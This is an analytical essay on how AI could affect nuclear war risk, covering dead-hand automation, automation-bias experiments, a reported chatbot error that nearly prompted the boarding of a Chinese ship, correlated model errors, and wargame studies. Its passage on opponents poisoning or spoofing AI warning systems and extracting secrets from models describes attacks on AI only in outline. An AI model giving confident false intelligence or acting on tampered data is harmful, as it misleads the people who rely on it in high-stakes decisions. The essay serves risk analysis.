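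Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, suggest another way to improve the president's choice. They write that presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises and so would face the real decision without practice. Under their plan, a new president would work through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During a real attack, software would find the closest match and remind the president of the choice made in calmer conditions. Much of the benefit would come from the practice, which a president could have without AI.

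### Stronger deterrence

Deterrence depends on an opponent's belief that an attack would bring unacceptable retaliation. Scharre and Depp argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that properly used AI, with people controlling every launch, could strengthen this belief by improving warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient. The main reply is that the same technology can make the other side less sure it could retaliate. Shanahan warns that if AI could track a state's mobile missiles or submarines, this doubt would make the state more tempted to strike first. Saltini adds that rivals may respond to one state's advances with new weapons or cyberattacks.

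A more radical argument is that automation can make nuclear threats more believable. A threat against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer could have a similar effect, since a computer would not back down out of fear.

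*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three survey experiments that tested this argument. The results first appeared in 2025 as *Out of the Loop*. The researchers recorded their predictions before collecting the data. Each participant read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order. The researchers then asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and whether Britain should help with the attack.

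In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the British public each saw one version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's line (20%, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the ordinary threat). Still, between 42% and 47% of participants supported crossing it. The automated version also raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. It did not increase support for military spending, although Schwartz and Horowitz had expected it to, to the disadvantage of the country making the threat.

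Some of the wording may have exaggerated the effect, because it stated outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. For the second experiment, in February 2024, the researchers removed that sentence and its counterpart and recruited about 1,060 people. Participants again found the automated threat more believable. They were again less willing to cross the line, but this time the difference was too small to rule out chance.

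The third experiment, in October 2024, involved 117 Members of Parliament. Because the group was small, each member read both versions, in random order. Support for crossing the line was about nine points lower under the automated threat, but the members put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both versions. They also saw no greater risk of an accident under the automated threat.

The MPs became more cautious without finding the automated threat more believable. This is an odd result for the theory, which predicts that people back down because they believe the threat more. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought it easier to explain a retreat to voters.

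The experiments moderately support the idea that automation strengthens a threat somewhat. They are weaker evidence about a real crisis, because participants' answers had no consequences and the text told them that the system was switched on, which might be the hardest thing for a government to prove. The threat also came from an invader, so the experiments show how automation might help an aggressor as well as a defender. Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend that any state build one.

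### The case for and against an American "dead hand"

A few writers do want the United States to build one. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. They quoted an engineer at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six minutes from launch to impact. They considered three options that each had serious drawbacks: building forces that could better survive a first strike, striking first on evidence that an enemy was about to attack, and placing American missiles close enough to put rivals under the same time pressure. Their remaining option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and order the launch. Unlike Perimeter, it would fit the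 response to the attack.

As their 2024 article describes it, the system would normally run in manual mode, as an aid to the president. In a nuclear crisis, the president could switch it to automatic and tell the opponent, in the hope of deterring an attack. As a safeguard, several algorithms of different designs would examine the same data, and a person would have to step in if the algorithms disagreed.

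O'Brien rejects the idea that the threat has changed so much. The Avangard, a Russian hypersonic glider, is hard to track but slower over long distances than an ordinary missile, so it would give leaders more warning. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast have threatened Washington for decades. With US submarines at sea, a president could still wait before responding.

The objections to the machine itself are at least as serious. An automatic system would be most active when an enemy is deceiving some of its sensors and destroying others, which are the worst conditions for software. O'Brien argues that a system cautious enough to handle this safely would no longer solve the problem it was built for. The safeguard in the 2024 plan has the same weakness. If the algorithms disagree, the decision goes back to a person, but the system exists for cases in which that person is dead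 or out of time. If they agree, it may be because they were all trained on the same simulated attacks. At the invented false-alarm rate used earlier, a month in automatic mode would carry about a 0.3% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College also made the risk of accidental launch central to his criticism, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019).

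An override would reduce that risk, but it would also let a president back down. The more easily a president can stop the machine, the less it adds to the threat's credibility, so no design can be both fully safe and fully credible.

O'Brien also lists cheaper ways to make retaliation certain, including mobile command posts, sealed orders for submarine captains to open if the government is gone, and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight. These seem clearly preferable to a dead hand for the United States, whose submarines already ensure that it can retaliate. The speakers in ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI* likewise argue that the United States doesn't need an automated chain of command, but they think Russia does. More generally, Horowitz expects that the less a state trusts its ability to retaliate, the more likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. O'Brien's reassurance about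 submarines would be irrelevant to a government that fears losing its leaders and its few missiles in one strike.

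## How could AI raise the risk of nuclear war while humans keep launch authority?

A promise of human control rules out a machine that launches by itself, but a leader could still use nuclear weapons because of a false report, or out of fear that the other side is about to destroy the weapons meant for retaliation. AI could contribute to either without being connected to the launch system. In a 2025 SIPRI study, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argue that even AI with a purely conventional role matters for nuclear risk, because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. American early-warning satellites are used to detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander system fires missiles that can carry either kind of warhead.

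Escalation is *deliberate* when a state intends it, *inadvertent* when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and *accidental* when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act. False information can cause any of the three. A threat to a state's retaliatory forces mainly risks deliberate escalation, in which leaders strike first because they think waiting would be worse.

No nuclear war has started in any of these ways, so much of the case rests on argument and analogy. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) take the danger of unintended escalation seriously but call the discussion of AI's role in it "largely speculative".

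### The sceptics' case

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers are worrying about the wrong thing, because no leader would let a machine make the most important decision of their life or follow its advice against their own judgement. An elected leader who proposed this would face a public in which only 3% think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders guard their power even more closely. In China, for example, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, holds launch authority.

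The essay adds that militaries have less use for AI in nuclear war than in conventional war. In Iran, AI helped American and Israeli forces find moving targets, strike them and check the results, repeatedly for weeks. Nuclear weapons are mostly aimed at large targets chosen in advance. The essay also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence about ordinary procurement, but a military is unlikely to publicize its most secret nuclear projects.

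The essay accepts that AI makes a nuclear war started by humans more likely, through arms races, misperception and faster weapons, so it disagrees with SIPRI and Shanahan on a narrower point than its title suggests. The dispute is over whether the feared scenarios require a leader who either asks an AI for advice about a strike or has already handed over the decision. If AI can affect the choice of a leader who has done neither, the essay is much less reassuring.

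### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. In a nuclear crisis, it could begin when software mislabels a truck as a missile launcher. A tired analyst accepts the label, a superior reads it as the analyst's own judgement, and by the time it reaches the president, it looks as if several people have checked it. SIPRI adds that understanding the software does not always prevent this, because an operator may have too little time, or too much data, to check the result.

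The problem is older than current AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries misidentified a British jet and an American one as missiles and shot them down, killing three crew. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by the Israeli magazine *+972* that, in the more recent war in Gaza, soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that picked out suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

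Such cases can't show whether people deferred to a machine out of trust, haste or indifference, so experiments are useful. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn registered their predictions, then tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The researchers measured reliance on the advice by how often people switched.

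People's reliance on the AI varied with how much they already knew about the technology. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance was also affected by people's general trust in AI, the difficulty of the task and whether the adviser was described as highly competent or well tested. Horowitz and Kahn measured participants' knowledge rather than assigning it, so the experiment can't show how a training course would change reliance. The pattern is still a concern for the Pentagon, because many users of its AI platform probably know only a little about AI.

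Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a larger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, several hundred participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians. They then had to recall whether a given image had shown an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

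Neither experiment tested warning officers, who have training, colleagues and a second sensor to consult. There is good evidence that people over-trust machines in military-style tasks, but only indirect evidence that nuclear staff would. This bias can affect people several levels below the leader, in posts like Petrov's, so the sceptics' point about self-confident leaders doesn't answer the concern. The poll does little to answer it either, because people may tell a pollster that they distrust AI and still defer to a machine that contradicts them.

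### Confident false output and the Chinese ship

Confabulation becomes more dangerous when someone copies a model's false statement into a report without saying where it came from, because later readers have no reason to doubt it. SIPRI's study distinguishes puzzles, in which the data contain the answer, from mysteries, such as what an opponent intends. AI is better at puzzles, but a recent case shows that it can get those wrong too, with serious results.

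*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes the case, citing four people familiar with it. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces began planning to intercept the ship.

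Two of the four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship. One of those two and another source said that military planes were already in the air, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst had produced it with AI help and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

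*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of how the error arose. The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (information from intercepted communications) and produced the false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which seems to have made it look like any other. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

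CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that its destination is also unreported. The published accounts do not name the chatbot or give the analyst's question, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot invented the components or misread an ambiguous entry, such as industrial equipment that also has nuclear uses. Keating points out that nobody has explained exactly how officials found the error. A routine check may have caught it, which would mean the safeguards worked, though very late, or the military may have been lucky that one person happened to be curious. The Pentagon did not comment, so the public account rests on four anonymous sources.

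Keating thinks the case looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but what the analyst did to check the answer is unknown. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and once served as an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident, even though it also makes the source much harder to see.

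An older case suggests that this kind of error doesn't need AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks, but an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. This is a reason to treat "almost started a war" as one person's opinion. Even after a forced boarding in 2026, China would have had to respond with force, and both governments would have had to keep escalating, before the use of nuclear weapons became a possibility. But the *Yinhe* dispute left weeks for diplomacy, whereas in 2026 forces were ready to board based on the report.

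So the case is fairly strong evidence that a chatbot's error can reach commanders and prompt forces to move, but much weaker evidence about the risk of nuclear war. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching them.

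The case also contradicts the claim that AI must either advise a leader directly or take over the decision. The commanders had neither asked a machine for advice nor delegated anything to one. As far as they knew, they were reading an ordinary report from their staff. The sceptics are right that people made the important choices, since an analyst asked the chatbot the question, believed its answer and passed it on. But without the chatbot, the analyst might have reached no conclusion.

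### Shorter decision times

AI lets one side find and strike targets faster. The other side then has less time to work out what is happening, and its leaders may launch their nuclear weapons for fear of losing them. SIPRI considers this most dangerous for states prepared to launch on warning, such as Russia and the United States. France has no such policy, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives them more time to discover a mistake.

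The war with Iran is good evidence of the faster pace. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that the Maven system enabled American forces to strike 1,000 targets on the first day. According to AI Frontiers, they had hit more than 10,000 by the end of the fourth week. Iran had no nuclear weapons that it might fear losing. In a war with China, strikes on command posts and missile bases at that rate could leave Beijing very little time to judge whether they were aimed at its nuclear forces. This last step is an inference, because no such war has occurred.

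The sceptics accept that speed is a danger but attribute it to hypersonic gliders, missiles that manoeuvre on their way to the target. The AI Frontiers essay argues that AI-assisted navigation lets these weapons avoid sensors until late in flight, cutting a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes to under ten. This seems overstated for long-range gliders, because a large rocket lifts them and infrared satellites can see it at launch, as they would with an ordinary missile. Gliders do reduce warning after launch, because ground radars confirm the attack later and nobody can tell early on where the glider will land. O'Brien's point about the Russian glider's lower speed also counts against the essay.

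The essay is more convincing about how people decide when they have little time. Leaders tend to fix on the first ideas proposed. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials raised many of the most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them. If the crisis had lasted only hours, it might have ended before they dropped those options. AI could also restore some of this time, as Messmer argues, but a commander who expects the enemy to act sooner has much less freedom to use it for thinking.

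### Errors that systems share

Agreement between AI systems, like agreement between sensors, helps only if they can fail independently. If several systems use the same model or learned from the same data, a single flaw can cause the same error in all of them. An officer who saw three such systems agree would become more confident, although the agreement added almost no information. Shanahan also fears cascading errors, in which one model's mistake becomes the next model's input and small faults grow as they move up the chain.

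Saltini and Pan suggest an *event tree*, a method that engineers use to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. Theirs begins with an AI system that produces false threat data. Backup systems may correct the data. If they don't, human operators may check it against the original source. If both checks fail, the data go on to the people who draft strike recommendations. With one more branch for the leader's decision, the yearly risk is:

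risk = false reports per year × P(backup misses) × P(operators miss, given that the backup missed) × P(leader acts, given that both missed)

Suppose, for illustration, that there is one false report a year and that each of the three probabilities is 1 in 100. The risk is then 1 in a million per year. Now suppose that the operators check the report with a tool built on the same model as the backup. They still miss 1 false report in 100 overall, but when the backup misses one, they now miss it half the time too. The risk rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 20,000 per year, although neither check has become less accurate when tested alone.

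No public measurements of shared errors exist for military systems, but some exist for commercial language models. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A military that buys from two suppliers may therefore get less protection against errors than it expects.

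Different offices can share the same error without AI. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about Iraqi biological weapons relied heavily on a single defector, known as Curveball, whose story reached policymakers through several official documents. AI could make such shared errors more common, because a few companies supply most of the leading models and one model can answer questions in hundreds of offices at once, although sceptics could reasonably say that this is not a new kind of problem.

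### Corrupted data and fabricated media

An opponent could tamper with the data that an AI system learns from or reads, so that it reports an attack that isn't happening or misses a real one. SIPRI's study also warns of attacks that extract secrets from a model, such as the location of key facilities, and attacks that shut a system down when officers need it most. Shanahan describes fake audio or video of a leader making threats, and disinformation written to set off the indicators that intelligence agencies watch for signs of war. If a fake leads one government to raise its alert level, its rival will see real preparations and may respond to them.

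An AI-generated fake that persuades leaders an attack is likely can be dangerous even if it doesn't fool a satellite, because people who already expect an attack find a false alarm far more believable.

Fabricated statements have already reached leaders of nuclear-armed states. In 2016 an invented news story claimed that a former Israeli defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The story was crude and did not need AI. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have since reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. These incidents show that leaders can believe fakes, or at least repeat them. No fake is publicly known to have changed the alert level of nuclear forces, and governments can check a video using their own intelligence and direct lines to rivals.

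Data can be wrong without any interference by an enemy. Outdated information was the likely cause of the strike on the school in Minab, according to Keating. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report on the investigation, which found that the military had missed an analyst's note identifying the building as a school and that its systems did not exchange information. The case supports the sceptics' emphasis on human failures. It also shows that final approval is a weak safeguard when the person giving it sees only what the system has collected.

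### Tracking the forces meant for retaliation

AI could weaken a state's second-strike capability by combining satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and public data to find its mobile missiles and submarines. SIPRI is most concerned about *counterforce* systems, which can attack an opponent's military forces, including its nuclear ones. These capabilities could create the temptation to strike first that Shanahan described. A threatened state may also disperse its missiles or put them on higher alert, and its opponent may become bolder.

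The danger depends heavily on the size of the arsenal. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each mobile launcher, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all *n* launchers is then 0.9 to the power *n*.

| Launchers | Chance that the attacker destroys all of them | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 12% | 2 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 10 |

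The figures are invented, but they illustrate why Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large, varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, while small ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because software that learned to recognise one type of launch vehicle from above might find nearly every vehicle of that type at once. A larger fleet would then add much less protection.

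Public evidence of AI-aided tracking mostly concerns targets that are easier to find than submarines. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a Chinese firm that claimed to have located more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft within days by cross-checking ship and flight data. The firm had earlier claimed to have followed B-52 bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. American officials doubted that such firms could break into the communications of stealth aircraft. Schuler notes that Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked user who had used Claude to build software for tracking US naval positions from public sources. Neither case suggests that AI can keep track of submerged submarines, which do not broadcast their positions as surface ships and aircraft often do.

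According to SIPRI's study, Ukraine has attacked part of Russia's nuclear force, using AI-enabled drones in strikes on bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, even though its 2024 nuclear doctrine gives more weight to attacks from the air and explicitly mentions drones. This offers some reassurance about a state with hundreds of other missiles in silos and submarines, but it is a poor guide to what a state with a few dozen launchers would do.

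AI could raise the risk of nuclear war by making mobile nuclear missiles easier to find. The AI Frontiers essay largely passes over this danger, which is the biggest gap in its argument. It compares conventional targeting to finding a needle in a moving haystack and gives the example of American drones hunting hidden Iranian missiles. Finding a mobile nuclear missile is a similar problem, so software that can find one kind of missile can probably help find the other, and a government under attack can't know which kind the attacker is looking for. Humans would still decide whether to launch, but if the nuclear missiles really were vulnerable, a leader who understood AI perfectly might be the most tempted to use them early.

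### Fear of the opponent's AI

Fear can cause the same reactions even if the technology doesn't work. A government that believes its rival can track its missiles or has automated launch decisions may build more weapons or keep them on higher alert. The rival then responds in turn. Shanahan warns that merely perceiving AI or weaker human oversight in a rival's nuclear command could be destabilising. SIPRI's study suggests that China's nuclear build-up is probably driven partly by fear of advanced American conventional weapons, which China expects to become more autonomous. If so, this fear is already affecting nuclear forces.

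This argument has more historical support than most of the others. In the 1950s Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more bombers, and then far more missiles, than it did. The AI Frontiers essay argues that these false beliefs contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. Analysts could correct such errors by counting missiles in photographs, but they can't count AI that way, and a model's test score reveals little about how it would perform in battle.

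The essay also argues that leaders will tolerate a smaller disadvantage in AI than in older weapons. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, or 16% as many, but leaders now seem to think that falling behind in AI would mean losing everything. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", and the current US National Security Strategy calls AI decisive for the future. But Britain, France and India are all well behind in AI and have not behaved as if their deterrents had stopped working. Governments' talk of a race may reflect their budget aims more than how they would act in a crisis.

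If fear of a rival's AI is dangerous in itself, a pledge to keep AI away from nuclear launch can be useful even when it doesn't change what the country making it would do, provided that the rival believes it. The sceptics' argument therefore partly undermines their essay's conclusion that such pledges are symbolic because leaders would never have given up that power anyway. Rivals may struggle to believe a pledge, though, because there is no simple way to verify it, as Saltini and Pan point out.

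## What can wargames show about nuclear escalation?

Only the United States has used nuclear weapons in war, in 1945, when no other country had any. So nobody has seen how two nuclear-armed governments behave after one of them attacks with a nuclear weapon. Bethany Goldblum, a nuclear engineer at Berkeley, said in Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* that researchers don't want real-world experiments. Wargames let them study what people do in a simulated crisis instead.

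### How a wargame works

Designers start with a scenario, which sets out the countries, their forces and how the crisis began. Players then form teams, each often acting as an imaginary cabinet. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming specialist at Stanford, told The Record that her sessions look more like a National Security Council meeting than people moving model tanks across a map. Each team argues about what to do and submits a move. Umpires decide what the moves lead to, a step called *adjudication*, and describe the new situation. The teams then move again. After the last move, players explain their choices in a debrief.

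Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, divide wargames by purpose. Some are for training, and a good one teaches its players something regardless of the outcome. Others help researchers or planners answer a question. Designers use an *exploratory* game to take a first look at an unfamiliar problem, such as a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, and may run it only once or twice. An *analytic* game, at its best, works like an experiment in which designers change one feature, hold the rest constant and repeat the game with many players. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, write that most of the self-described analytic games they have reviewed fall short of this because they have too few control runs or lack an adequate measure of chance.

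Researchers can also use a *formal model*, which derives behaviour from assumptions about what leaders want. In a very simple one, a state compares the loss it expects if it strikes first (F) with the loss it expects if the enemy strikes first (D). If p is the chance that the enemy will attack, waiting costs p × D on average, so the state should strike first when

p > F ÷ D

If F is 60 and D is 100, leaders would strike once they thought an attack was more than 60% likely. A weakness in the state's command system would raise D and so lower the threshold, because an enemy attack might prevent any retaliation. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the model can't show whether leaders reason this way or what value they would give p.

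Survey experiments, like the ones on automated threats, collect human answers, and researchers can cheaply recruit hundreds or thousands of people. But each person usually answers alone within minutes, and no opponent reacts. Respondents may also read less carefully than wargame players. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) compared an online version of their wargame with a survey using the same material. They found that 97.5% of the players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73% of the survey respondents.

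### Senior officials in the Cold War

Games about political crises rather than battles developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) says that RAND's analysts were mostly men, that many had fled or lived through the Second World War, and that few treated nuclear war lightly. In the 1960s, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the Air Force general Curtis LeMay played in the Sigma games on Vietnam, according to the Hoover Institution. Each Sigma game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run, War on the Rocks reports.

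Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records of games like these to ask why officials held back from nuclear attack. The study covers 26 games from 1958 to 1972. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, summarises how many of the records contain each kind of reason:

| Reason for restraint | Games |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 12 |
| Nuclear weapons would not be useful militarily | 9 |
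| Damage to the country's reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Setting a precedent | 1 |

In a game called DETEX, the designers tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as they could. The players still didn't see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks.

Ludvik takes the small number of ethical arguments as evidence that few policymakers shared a nuclear taboo. This goes a little too far, because officials may have taken the norm for granted, or felt that arguments about retaliation and military usefulness sounded more professional than moral ones. The records do suggest that practical arguments were enough to settle the matter in most of these discussions.

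A bigger problem is that some of the restraint may need no explanation. One of the games appears in Pauly's data only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO forces did nothing, nobody would have expected the players to use nuclear weapons. Ludvik notes that a reader would have to check the original records to find out.

### Proud Prophet

Proud Prophet, the most famous nuclear wargame, simulated a war between NATO and the Soviet Union and ended differently. Several hundred American officers and officials began the secret game in June 1983 with twelve days of round-the-clock play. Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on the game of chicken, led the umpires. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the final American decisions through stand-ins, so the players didn't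 know the two men were involved.

War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an essay by Frank Jones of the US Army War College, describes how the game unfolded. The Soviet side used a biological weapon against Bonn, invaded West Germany and attacked NATO air bases with chemical weapons. When its forces began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviet team responded in kind. Both sides then moved to longer-range nuclear weapons within Europe, then to strategic strikes on military targets, which also damaged cities. The two sides explained their actions to each other over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger finally ordered a general nuclear attack, the last step in NATO's doctrine, and the simulated war killed half a billion people.

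The usual lesson is that following existing plans led to a nuclear war that neither side wanted. According to Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, Weinberger and Vessey abandoned several ideas afterwards, including launch on warning and early nuclear use. Others put more weight on misunderstanding. The official report noted that, even in a game, signals one side thought simple and clear were hard for the other to understand. Phillip Karber, who helped to create Proud Prophet and stood in for Weinberger, said American players had expected the Soviets to accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike. On this view, the Soviet refusal showed that the Americans had misunderstood Soviet doctrine.

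Karber's conclusion has a weakness, because the "Soviets" were Defense Department staff, intelligence analysts and other Americans, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Their refusal to stop shows that two groups of Americans disagreed about how the Soviets would behave. Weinberger would have benefited from learning this, but it is not evidence of what Moscow would have done. The hotline result is more persuasive, because the two teams misread each other even though they shared a language, a culture and in many cases an employer. Real adversaries would probably find it harder to understand each other's messages.

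The Pentagon has released the official report only with heavy redactions, so most published details come from a few people, two of whom took part. The game was also played only once, and other players, or the same players a week later, might not have escalated beyond the artillery shells.

In a more recent game about a war between the United States and China, three of 15 runs ended in general nuclear war, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024). That is 20%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 4% to 48%. Repeating a game helps narrow this range, but researchers would need many more runs for a precise estimate.

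### SIGNAL

Researchers can get more runs by putting the game online. SIGNAL is a browser game in which three players each run an imaginary country on a map of hexagons. Two of the three have nuclear weapons. Over five rounds, they compete for the best score by building towns and bases, gathering resources and keeping their territory. In each round, players first hint at what they might do by placing tokens and face-down cards, and they may bluff. They then decide which cards to play. The software applies the rules, so no umpire has to judge the outcome of each move.

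*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used SIGNAL to test whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. In 209 games, the nuclear players had only high-yield weapons, which each permanently destroyed six hexagons. In another 216 games, they also had low-yield weapons, which each destroyed one hexagon, and weapons that disabled infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. The players included students and paid online workers.

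Players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games, whether or not they had the smaller ones, according to a statistical model fitted to the results. Some of this nuclear use came from the fixed ending, because a player who attacks in the last round has no retaliation to fear. When Reddie and Goldblum leave out that round, the figures fall to about 61% without the smaller weapons and 66% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Women were less likely than men to use nuclear weapons first. The published analysis doesn't give players' reasons for their choices.

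Reddie and Goldblum also gave 208 people a survey with similar crises and the same weapons. About 33% of respondents with only high-yield weapons recommended nuclear use at some point, compared with about 64% of those who also had low-yield weapons. A researcher with only the survey would have concluded that low-yield weapons greatly increase the danger, but they had almost no effect in the game.

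The survey's format may explain part of the gap. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, so they could add a small nuclear strike without giving up another option. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's top recommendation, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The game is also limited, because players who already use nuclear weapons in most games have less room to become more aggressive.

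The 73% figure is very weak evidence about real leaders, because a SIGNAL player who destroys six hexagons kills nobody and aims only to finish ahead of two strangers. Comparing versions of the game is more useful, because both groups played under the same artificial conditions.

### A crisis with a hacked command system

Schneider and colleagues kept the format of a discussion around a table but repeated the game with 115 teams, 580 players in total, at universities, military colleges, a weapons laboratory and online. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", which had the same forces as its rival, "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State incited an uprising in a disputed region and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

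The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. In the first, teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons for a time. In the second, teams learned that Other State had such a weapon against them. In the third, both sides had the weapon, and in the fourth, neither did. Each team wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from a list of 16 actions, and members then answered a survey about their reasons. No opposing team or adjudicator responded to the plans, so apart from the assigned conditions, every team faced the same situation.

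No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, although a third put their nuclear forces on alert. In the second, 81% went on alert and 9% used nuclear weapons. All the teams that did so had the cyber weapon:

| Condition | Nuclear use in the second scenario |
|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and own weakness | 11% |
| Own weakness only | 0% |
| Neither | 0% |

This contradicts half of the simple model. The model correctly predicts that a state able to block retaliation will be more willing to strike, because the cyber weapon lowers F. But it also predicts that a state with a vulnerable command system will be tempted to strike early, and the vulnerable teams became more cautious. Several of their players said they doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work, which would also make a first strike less attractive. This somewhat eases the fear that leaders will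 "use or lose" their weapons, though the figures for nuclear use are based on only about ten teams.

Players also trusted their own cyber weapon far more than the evidence justified. The handouts described the weapon and the weakness in nearly identical words, with the same warnings about how long the effect would last. But teams tended to build plans around the weapon and assume they could fix the weakness. Over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon still included one in their plans for the second scenario. Many teams that had one combined it with air strikes or special forces raids on Other State's nuclear weapons.

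To make retaliation certain despite the weakness, some teams gave launch authority to lower-level commanders. Some planned to automate it, which is the finding most relevant to the debate about AI. One team wrote of "dead hand orders" to its strategic forces. The teams arrived at something like Lowther and McGiffin's idea within a three-hour exercise, without anyone suggesting it to them. Schneider and colleagues find this alarming because of the risk of an accidental launch.

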